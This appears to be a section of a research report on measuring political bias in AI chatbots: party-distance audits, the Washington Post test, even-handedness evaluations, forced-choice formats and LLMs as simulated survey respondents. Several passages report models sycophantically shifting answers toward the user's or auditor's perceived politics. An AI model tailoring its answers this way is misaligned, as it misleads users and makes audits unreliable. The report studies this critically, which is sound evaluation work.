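For the writing tasks, the team translated 77 requests that Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) had collected from real conversations with chatbots for *IssueBench*. The requests included essays, speeches, press releases and social media posts. Each combination of issue and task came in a neutral version, a version calling the proposal a good idea and a version calling it a bad one. With 107 issues, 77 tasks and three versions, that made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all.

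Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each text into one of five categories, from arguing only for the proposal (+2) to arguing only against it (−2), with refusals counted separately. The researchers have not yet finished checking its sorting against human judgement. They averaged the scores for the neutral prompts on each issue and measured the distance to each party's position, which the voting-advice tools code as −2, −1, +1 or +2. Some of the average distances are below, with the parties ordered from left to right.

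| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

Every model was numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Four of the models were almost equally far from the Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats, while Grok was 0.35 points closer to the Sweden Democrats.

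A model can score "near the centre" without expressing centrist views, because the scoring puts any model that takes no side in the middle. Suppose one party "agrees" with every proposal (+1) and another "completely agrees" (+2). A model that writes balanced text scores 0 on every proposal, so it is one point from the first party and two from the second, even though it has expressed no view and both parties support the proposals. The Social Democrats might come out closest partly because they take milder positions than other parties. Similarly, base models appeared to represent the most divided groups of Americans because their answers were evenly spread. The published distances do not separate the effect of milder positions from real agreement.

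GPT mostly wrote balanced text, which made up at least half of its output on 77 of the 107 issues. Other models reached the middle partly by supporting proposals from both sides. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, though these proposals come from opposite political sides. No model mostly argued against any proposal when the prompt was neutral. The prompts may explain this, since one "neutral" example asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a case in favour.

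This tendency to go along with the proposal also complicates the findings about Grok. Grok was more supportive than the others of life sentences for teenagers (+1.07 against an average of +0.36) and of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22 against −0.03). It was also the model that most often argued only in favour of a proposal, so some of the gap could come from this tendency. But Grok was less supportive of a third legal gender (−0.46 against +0.83) and more supportive of repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92 against +0.79). Agreeing with proposals cannot explain both results, so Grok was more conservative at least on legal gender recognition.

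In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects the pattern to Grok's owner, Elon Musk. Johansson notes that Musk has said he wants the model to be closer to his own politics, and sees more of those values in Grok's texts. The texts do match Musk's politics, and the 2025 changes make the explanation credible, but the Swedish data alone could not establish it because they contain only one version of Grok.

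### The Washington Post's test

An American test from the same summer looks very different. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) reports that a Washington Post reporter asked six models political questions and requested 30-word answers. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

| Developer or model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
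|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The questions came from a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which used 30. All the percentages in the table fit 30 answers per model. OpenAI's model gave 24 answers with only left-leaning positions and one with only right-leaning positions, a clear lean to the left. Grok's figures correspond to 12 and 10. A difference of two answers is weak evidence that Grok leans left, and Schorr's headline fits Grok and Gemini poorly.

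Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models made by eight companies. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats mostly saw it too, so the result does not come only from conservatives' suspicion of technology companies. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's, and the two companies compared the same way in the Post's test a year later. People saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

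Perceived slant is useful to measure because a chatbot that half its users consider partisan has a problem whatever the cause. But it only measures how answers come across. An answer can seem slanted because it leaves out a serious argument or because the evidence on that question favours one party's position, and readers' ratings do not show which.

### Why the Swedish and American results differ

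Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as the political middle. *Testing AI Chatbots for Political Bias* (Sexton, 2026) quotes the Post's examples of positions that OpenAI's model endorsed, including higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care, in which the government pays for everyone's treatment. Swedish healthcare is already mostly tax-funded, so defending public funding puts a text on the left in the United States but hardly places it on either side in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues make a similar point about the parties. In the American study whose method they borrowed, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

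OpenAI's model, however, wrote the most balanced texts of any in the Swedish test and gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's. National politics cannot explain this difference, because whether a text covers both sides depends much less on where the political centre lies. The difference between the tasks is a likelier explanation. In Sweden the model could write several hundred words in a format such as an essay or a speech. The Post allowed 30 words and asked questions that present a choice, such as whether colleges should keep or eliminate their diversity programmes.

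An Anthropic spokesperson raised this objection at the time, saying that the test did not reflect how most people use the company's products and that Claude usually has more space for context when it discusses politics. This is a reasonable description of normal use, but it does not excuse every result. Gemini had the same 30 words and presented both sides in 93% of its answers, so the limit does not force a model to take a side. The limit may show which side a model takes when it has no room to hedge. The versions of OpenAI's model may also have differed between the tests. Asking the same model the same questions at both lengths would show how much each factor matters.

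Neither test gave the models any information about the person asking. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that all 21 models in a Brazilian study shifted towards the user's views. Some of the measured slant may therefore be a response to hints in the questions. The section "How answers change with the person asking" discusses this possibility.

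### Neutrality as a rule

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not directly regulate what companies offer the public.

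The two principles can conflict. If one party's position rests on a false claim, a truthful answer will favour the other party. The rule about intention is also hard to check from outside, because a developer's deliberate slant looks the same as one from the training text. Buyl and colleagues warn that governments can abuse vague neutrality rules for political ends, and they prefer transparency and competition between developers. De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", since any answer has to emphasise something.

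Disagreement about what counts as neutral does not rule out testing. People who disagree about what a neutral answer on taxation would be can still agree that a chatbot should not write a polished essay for one side and a cursory paragraph for the other. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from a test based on this idea. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with one request in each pair from the left and the other from the right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic's use of its own model as the judge is an obvious weakness, though the judge rated two competitors slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.1.

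A model can help equally with mirrored requests and still have a strong default leaning. In Sweden, Grok argued for a proposal in 93% of cases when the prompt called it a good idea and against it in 97% when the prompt called it a bad one. The other models had similar rates, but Grok still differed noticeably from them when the prompt gave no direction. A model could therefore pass Anthropic's test and do badly on the Post's.

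OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, covers more kinds of behaviour. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and a model grades the replies for five faults: stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. That figure covers every reply, including recipes and computer code, and only a small share of conversations are about politics. It therefore gives little idea of how often answers to political questions are slanted, and it does not necessarily conflict with the Post's 80%.

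Chatbots can also stay neutral by declining to choose. A study reported in Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) found that chatbots generally avoided recommending a party before the election, and that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.

These rules and tests all concern fairness between sides, which is different from representing the public. When questioned by the Post, OpenAI's model answered that the popular vote should replace the electoral college, the state-by-state system for electing the US president. The Post counted that as a left-leaning position, but it is also a majority position. In a 2024 Pew survey, 63% of Americans preferred the popular vote and 35% wanted to keep the electoral college.

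With only two options, the alignment score from the OpinionQA study is 1 minus the gap between the model's share for an option and the public's. The public favours the popular vote 64 to 36, so a chatbot that always favours it scores 0.64. An answer that gives both sides equal weight scores 0.86 if it counts as 50/50, so here the balanced answer is closer to public opinion than the majority view is. On a question that splits the public 90 to 10, the balanced answer scores 0.60 and the majority view 0.90. The two scores are equal when 75% of people are on one side. A balanced answer therefore resembles public opinion only when the public is fairly evenly divided, and otherwise exaggerates support for unpopular positions.

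Two-sided balance also leaves out people whose views do not match a party's. Sweden's voting-advice tools compare eight parties, while the Post's scoring allowed for only two sides. An answer could cover both parties' standard arguments on taxes and immigration and never mention that some Americans want both higher taxes on the rich and much less immigration. To reflect such people's views, a developer would have to ask them, as Anthropic did in an experiment described in "Chatbots trained on rules written by the public."

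## How answers change with the person asking

Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. Training on human feedback probably encourages this, since raters tend to prefer answers they agree with. Most audits of political bias, like the Swedish and Washington Post tests, tell the models nothing about the person asking, and readers usually take the result as the model's own leaning. But a model that adapts to its users may also adapt to an auditor, and the audit would then measure a mixture of the model's leaning and its adaptation to the auditor.

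In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether answers depend on who is asking. They kept the questions the same and changed one sentence about the person asking.

### One sentence about the asker

In April 2026 Törnberg and Schimmel gave three questionnaires to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Most of these models now have successors. One questionnaire was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that asks people whether they agree with 62 statements. Another was a 25-question Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types. The third and largest had 1,540 questions from the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA. For these questions, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to check whether each model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans'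 answers.

When given no information about the person asking, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. The lean was modest across the full Pew set, where their answers were closer to Democrats' on 57% to 63% of questions, and much clearer on the 500 questions that divide the parties most.

The researchers then repeated those 500 questions and the two quizzes with a sentence in front, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another version said "progressive Democrat" instead. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses. In a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions, the models first had to name the option the asker wanted to hear, then give their own answer.

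| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) | How often models named the Democratic option as the one the asker wanted (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker was a conservative Republican, every model's answers were closer to those of Republicans on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, and their answers stayed closer to those of Democrats on only 14% to 15% of questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed from left to right of centre. The sixth, GPT-4o, moved from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to +2 but stayed on the left.

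The Republican cue had a much larger effect than the progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel put the ratio at about 8 to 1, because the Republican cue moved answers an average of 0.081 towards Republicans' answers, while the progressive cue moved them 0.010 towards Democrats'. The direction of this difference is solid, since it was the same in all six models. The ratio is much less certain because 0.010 is so close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive cue's effect on the distance to Democrats was 0.000. The difference is less lopsided when measured by the share of questions, which shifted by 10 to 17 percentage points under the progressive cue and 28 to 62 under the Republican one.

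### A fixed leaning or a guess about the asker

One explanation is that the models have a left-of-centre lean of their own, which they depart from when a user seems to want something else. The other is that the lean is itself a response to whoever seems to be asking. A bare multiple-choice question looks like it comes from a pollster or an academic, so the model may give the answer that such a person would presumably like. Törnberg and Schimmel favour this second explanation, which they call accommodation. They accept that the models do lean left under the usual prompts, and they do not claim that the lean would vanish under a neutral prompt.

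The results clearly rule out a leaning that stays the same whoever asks. They show less clearly whether the default answers come from a guess about the asker, and the evidence on that is weaker than the paper suggests.

Törnberg and Schimmel rely heavily on a correlation of +0.80 between how far left a model leaned by default and how far right it moved under the Republican cue. They argue that a model with a real ideological commitment should resist a conservative asker, so they take the correlation as evidence that the models were accommodating the asker. But with only six models, the usual 95% interval around the correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, which includes the possibility of no relationship.

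The correlation could also come from arithmetic alone. Suppose one model's answers start out closer to Democrats' on 77% of questions, another's on 70%, and the Republican cue brings both down to 30%. The first has moved 47 points and the second 40, only because the first started further away. This would happen whether the models were guessing what the asker wanted to hear or taking the cue as an instruction to write like a conservative.

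The small effect of the progressive cue has a similar problem. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that it could be a ceiling effect, since models that already give mostly Democratic answers have little room to move further left. A rough calculation using the middle of each range in the table supports this. The models started at 73.5%. The progressive cue raised this to 89%, which is 15.5 of the 26.5 points available, or 58%. The Republican cue lowered it to 28.5%, which is 45 of the 73.5 points available, or 61%. Relative to the room available, the two cues were about equally strong. But the ceiling would exist whether the default answers came from a built-in leaning or from a guess about the asker, so the small effect doesn't show which explanation is right.

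The researchers also tried a neutral cue that described the asker as a university researcher auditing AI. Each model's share stayed within five points of its default, and the changes had no consistent direction. This shows that adding a sentence about the asker isn't enough to change the answers, and that the political content of the cue matters. The result is consistent with models already answering as if an academic were asking, but also with models having a leaning of their own that a neutral cue wouldn't change.

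The wording of the partisan cues is also ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is supposed to describe the asker, but a model could easily treat it as a request for a conservative's view. It would then be a persona prompt, and persona prompts are expected to change answers. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that some of the effect is probably instruction-following but not all of it. Their best evidence is a version in which the asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That version contains no request for a conservative answer, and it still moved the models' answers to the right, though by less.

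Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, more clearly separated the user's influence from the model's own views. They had 13 models write free-form comments on 450 invented news items, each with evidence for both sides. In one condition, background notes described the user as belonging to one of nine political groups, from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

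All 13 models shifted towards the position typical of the user's group, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. The large leftward shifts suggest that the progressive cue had a weak effect in Törnberg and Schimmel's study mostly because the answers there had little room to move further left. The shifts are still somewhat ambiguous, because the instructions told the models they were writing an analysis for this user, which may have led them to tailor it.

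Fu and colleagues also found that a model can react strongly to the user's group and hardly at all to the user's stated opinion, or the reverse. Llama 3.3 was among the models least affected by the user's group but the most affected by a stated opinion. Kimi K2.5 reacted more strongly to the group than almost any other model, but moved away from stated opinions. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right, toward the stereotype of the group and away from what the user had written. The exact size of that shift is uncertain, because the scoring models agreed less with each other when a prompt contained both a group and an opinion.

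These results are strong evidence that models accommodate a user they know something about. The evidence that they also accommodate an unknown user comes mostly from Törnberg and Schimmel, who asked models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, models named the Democratic option 75% of the time and the Republican one 11%. The 75% is close to the 87% for a declared progressive, and it is the strongest evidence that the default prompt is not neutral. But the models might have named the option they would choose anyway. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own answers can differ from what produces them.

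Their other tests fit less well with the idea that the models accommodate the asker. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of descriptions, usually because of the multiple-choice format. They placed this person at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle, so it isn't clear why such a person would want the Democratic answer three times out of four.

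If chatbots leaned Democratic mainly to accommodate liberal academics, the lean should also shrink when somebody else asks. Törnberg and Schimmel tried presenting the asker as an "ordinary American answering a survey", a retiree, and a student with civics homework. The first two moved answers away from Democrats by 0.035 and 0.032 on average, and the student had almost no effect. The Republican cue moved answers on the same questions by 0.469, about 13 times as far as the ordinary American did. GPT-5 moved more than the other models for the ordinary American, by 0.143, so a guess about the asker may account for more of its lean. For the other models, most of the default lean seems to remain when the asker is not an academic. The researchers did not ask the models what a retiree would want to hear. If the models had again chosen the Democratic option, accommodation would be a somewhat more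 plausible explanation.

The experiment therefore shows that a single default score is a poor guide to the answers a chatbot will give someone who says they are conservative. It does not settle how much of the default lean comes from a guess about the auditor, but the results for ordinary askers suggest that the guess accounts for a small part of it in most of these models.

### ChatGPT with memory on and off

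Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot as conservative Republicans, but ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations through a feature called memory. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University studied the effect of memory in ordinary accounts. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the four days up to 3 November, just before the midterm elections. The users told the researchers their party and other details, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT.

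A browser extension then sent questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some were about where the candidates stood on an issue or how tariffs had affected the country. Others were requests for voting advice, for example for a Texan who cared most about the cost of living. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers had used memory.

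ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers had to repeat their questions. They compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers under the same setting. Memory widened the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.08 points, towards the user's own party.

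ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only 2 of its 576 replies to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. One of these replies went to a Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy. The two rating models scored the answer to that person 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on. Since endorsements were so rare, the average shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

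All of these numbers are preliminary. The researchers published them quickly because of the election and warn that they may change as the methods and data improve. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a reissue published on 18 November, repeated the headline figures and the warning.

The small shift in Princeton's audit and the much larger one in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment measure different things. The audit measured the change in an average slant rating, while the experiment counted how many answers crossed from one party's side to the other's. A small change in a model's leaning can greatly change that count. If a model is 55% likely to choose option A and a cue lowers this to 45%, its most likely answer switches to option B, but a long written answer that weighs both options might change by only a sentence or two.

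The cues also differed in strength. Törnberg and Schimmel stated the asker's party and ideology right before the question, while ChatGPT's memory may contain only indirect hints about politics, or nothing at all. Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users and found psychological insights about the user in 52% of them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which models inferred aspects of people's age, income and education from details such as location and hobbies, but a guess based on hobbies is a much weaker signal than a declared party.

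Princeton's average may therefore hide large effects on a few people. If memory revealed the party of one user in ten, and only those users' answers moved, by 0.8 points, the average shift would be 0.08 points. A slight shift for everyone could produce the same average. The published averages also leave out whatever ChatGPT picks up without memory, which often includes a user's full name and approximate location.

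The results also depend on the questions. Törnberg and Schimmel used the 500 questions that divide the parties most, and nearly all of them ask for an opinion. Many of Princeton's questions were at least partly factual. For example, a candidate's position on corporate corruption is the same whoever asks about it. Finally, Törnberg and Schimmel sent their questions to the models through developers' interfaces with no system message, while Princeton tested the finished product with OpenAI's hidden instructions in place.

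### Forced choices and question format

The choice of chatbot and the wording of the prompt can greatly affect the answer. In an October 2026 test, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in US elections, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time and Grok chose Republicans 92% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

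Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the full counts for 479 races, with three answers per race from each model. GPT named a Democrat in 1,082 of its 1,437 answers and refused in 313, while Grok named a Republican in 952 and refused in 375. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races. So even under pressure to choose, whether a model named a candidate depended partly on how the question was asked.

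The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's objection that the developer interface does not reflect what people see when they use ChatGPT. Princeton's 2 recommendations in 576 answers support that objection. Parikh replies that simple prompts later got round the apps' refusals and produced largely the same recommendations. The preference seems to be present in both the apps and the developer interface, but most app users will not see it stated so openly. How often they do may depend on the chatbot. Princeton tested only ChatGPT, and *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the day before the election that chatbots were recommending candidates.

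In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues noted that most audits based on the Political Compass Test forced models to pick one of its four options. They found that models answered differently when free not to choose. The answers also changed with the way the prompt forced a choice and with small changes in wording. They changed again when models could reply in free text, as chatbots normally do.

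In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details change the score. They gave the test in 14 languages to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. For each condition, they sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer labels, option order and other features, then averaged the results.

Habitually picking the first option, like the preference for option A that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, can produce a false political score. In the standard order, the first option is "Strongly Disagree", and always choosing it gives +4.36 on the test's social scale, which runs from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). Debevc and colleagues cancelled this out by reversing the options and their labels. The smallest Gemma model then scored near the centre, but only because its answers had no consistent political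 direction. The larger models leaned left and libertarian. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers leaned that way, compared with 50% by chance.

Changing the language typically moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, or about 3% to 4% of the scale. A partisan cue had a much larger effect, moving DeepSeek-R1 across half the range of Törnberg and Schimmel's version of the test. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differed. Still, it suggests that careful averaging can remove much of the noise from language and wording, but cannot show how a model would have answered someone else.

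When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, it mostly gave milder versions of the same answers. On economic statements, the share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, but the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

### What "the model's opinion" can mean

People also adjust their answers to the person asking, and survey researchers have studied these interviewer effects for decades. It makes sense to ask what a person would say in private, but a model has no private answer, because every question comes in some format and with some hint, however faint, about who is asking. "The model's opinion" can therefore only be shorthand for a set of answers, one for each combination of asker and format. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that audits deliberately vary the asker and report how much the results change.

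Summing up those answers in one number requires deciding which askers count. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users reveal nothing about their politics, 10% declare themselves progressive Democrats and 10% conservative Republicans. Based again on the midpoints of the experiment's ranges, the answers would be closer to Democrats on 71% of the partisan questions. If every user declared a side and the two sides were equal in number, the figure would be 59% with the same model. No user would see that average, because the figure would be 89% for one half and 28.5% for the other.

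Comparisons between models are more reliable, provided every model gets the same prompt. Convovo gave GPT and Grok identical instructions and they chose opposite parties, so the difference must come from the models or the systems around them. But such a comparison only shows how the models answer one kind of person. Two models with the same default score could respond very differently to someone who says they are conservative, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did.

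In an MIT study of the 2024 election, chatbots' answers changed when users mentioned being a Democrat or Hispanic (Fortune, 2025). Cen, one of the researchers, suggests that chatbots should start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows. A conservative with a left-leaning opinion could then express it before the chatbot bases its answers on what conservatives usually think.

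## One chatbot used as a research subject

Some researchers have proposed studying a language model in place of people. They ask one chatbot a question, perhaps a thousand times, and treat its judgement and reasons as a guide to what people think. Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues wrote in *AI and the transformation of social science research* (2023) that language models "may supplant human participants for data collection". A very high correlation published the same year made the idea look plausible.

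### Moral ratings that matched the average

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of 464 actions from five published papers, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car. After seeing 16 examples, the model rated each action from −4 (very immoral) to +4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. The researchers had doubted that a language model could match human ratings this closely.

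A correlation measures whether two lists rise and fall together, and a high one is easy to get when the items range from cruelty to heroism. Suppose people give three bad acts average ratings of −2, −3 and −4, and three good acts 2, 3 and 4. A program that rates every bad act −4 and every good act +4 doesn't distinguish a minor wrong from a terrible one, but its ratings correlate with people's at 0.96.

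Averages also hide disagreement. An act's average rating is −1 if everybody rates it −1, but also if half the population rates it −4 and the other half +2. A model that answers −1 matches the average of both populations perfectly, though the second is divided. Dillion and colleagues compared only averages, so their correlation of 0.95 would have been the same however much people disagreed.

It is also unclear whose average the model matched. In one of the five sets of scenarios, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated above 0.93 with those of each gender and age group. This mostly shows that the groups' averages were similar, since two lists that each correlate at 0.93 with a third must correlate with each other at 0.73 or more. On an issue that divides the groups, no single set of ratings could match them all. Dillion and colleagues described their headline result as one anecdote, expected models to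 be most accurate for English speakers in the West, and warned that a model can act as "only a single participant".

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with four models and 30 of the scenarios, then changed a few words in each scenario to give it a different meaning. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered versions. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the originals and 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered versions. One original described cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him", and the altered version said "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

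The correlation dropped partly because people's average ratings of the altered scenarios were closer together, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if the model's errors are no larger. But some of the errors were very large. People gave an average rating of −1.35 to campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners, and GPT-4o-mini gave 3.81. People also disagreed strongly about that campaign. Their ratings had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2.93, compared with 0.07 for ten repeated answers from the model. Newer models may well read the altered sentences better, but that alone would not make their answers vary as people's do.

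### Psychology experiments rerun on GPT-3.5

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) looked at the spread of GPT-3.5's answers as well as their average. It used text-davinci-003, the version that Dillion and colleagues had tested. The experiments came from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated 28 psychology studies with thousands of people. Half of the studies would not work as plain text, for instance because they used pictures or handwriting. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, then ran each of the other 14 studies about 1,000 times at the model's default level of randomness.

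They could analyse only eight of the 14 studies. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three of the eight. It also agreed with the Many Labs 2 result in three, though not the same three. The people in Many Labs 2 had reproduced four of the eight original findings. A difference of one study is too small to show that the model was worse than people at reproducing them.

The effect sizes are more revealing. In one experiment, people tend to see an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat. The effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within each group, was 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 for GPT-3.5. An effect of 9.25 is almost unheard of in psychology, and it was this large because the model's answers hardly varied.

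In the other six studies, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a central question, which left little or no variation to compare. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste, morality or politics as if they had one right answer. The table shows some of these questions and what happened when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

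| Question | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film star's kiss or $50? | 51% kiss | 100% kiss | 100% kiss |
| The same choice, with a 1% chance of getting it | 47% kiss | 100% kiss | 54% kiss |
| May you push a man in front of a trolley to save five people? | 17% yes | 0% yes | Under 1% yes |
| Would you go to a distant shop for a discount on the expensive item? | 32% yes | 100% yes | Over 99% yes |
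| What are your politics? | 38% liberal, 39% moderate, 23% conservative | Over 99% conservative | Over 99% liberal |

A researcher who asked only the last question would have reported a conservative model or a liberal one, depending on the order of the answer options. But six of the nine "correct answers" stayed the same when the order was reversed, so option order does not explain all of them. Giving the model random personal details, such as age, race and religion, did not help vary its answers. On the trolley question, all 982 runs with such details gave the same answer.

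Later tests with other questions and newer models found similar bunching. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Gao and colleagues that used a number game. Players pick a number from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for choosing a number exactly one lower than their opponent's. The models almost always chose 19 or 20. People's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

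In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements of it. The models came close to the human split when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly divided, the GPT models' share of each verdict differed from the commenters' by about 34 percentage points on average, as it would if a model gave one verdict 84% of the time while people split 50 to 50. Reddit commenters are not a sample of the public, but the comparison still shows that the models left out most of the disagreement.

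### A thousand answers from one model

Repeating a question makes the result look like a survey. Suppose 52% of people support a proposal, and a model says yes 90% of the time. After $n$ runs, the usual 95% interval is

$$0.90 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{n}}$$

| Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 84% to 96% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |
| 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

With 1,000 runs, the interval precisely and correctly estimates how often the model's answer is yes. As an estimate of public opinion, it is off by 38 points. More runs only narrow it around the wrong number, because each run samples the model rather than the public.

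*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the same thing with rough numerical estimates. The study compared repeated answers from each of 15 small models. The differences between a model's answers to a question and its own average were practically uncorrelated, so averaging more answers removed the random scatter. But the averages were still off, and different models tended to be off in the same direction.

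Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, offer a more honest sample size. They ask how many randomly chosen people would give an estimate with the same average squared error as the model's. For a yes-or-no question where the true share is $p$ and the model's share is $q$, the answer is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(q-p)^2}=\frac{0.52\times0.48}{0.38^2}\approx1.7$$

In this example, the thousand runs are worth fewer than two people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses a related idea to correct the interval, calculating it from fewer simulated answers. Here the interval would reach 52% only if the researcher counted the thousand runs as about two. The right number depends on how much the model's answers differ from people's, so researchers still have to survey people.

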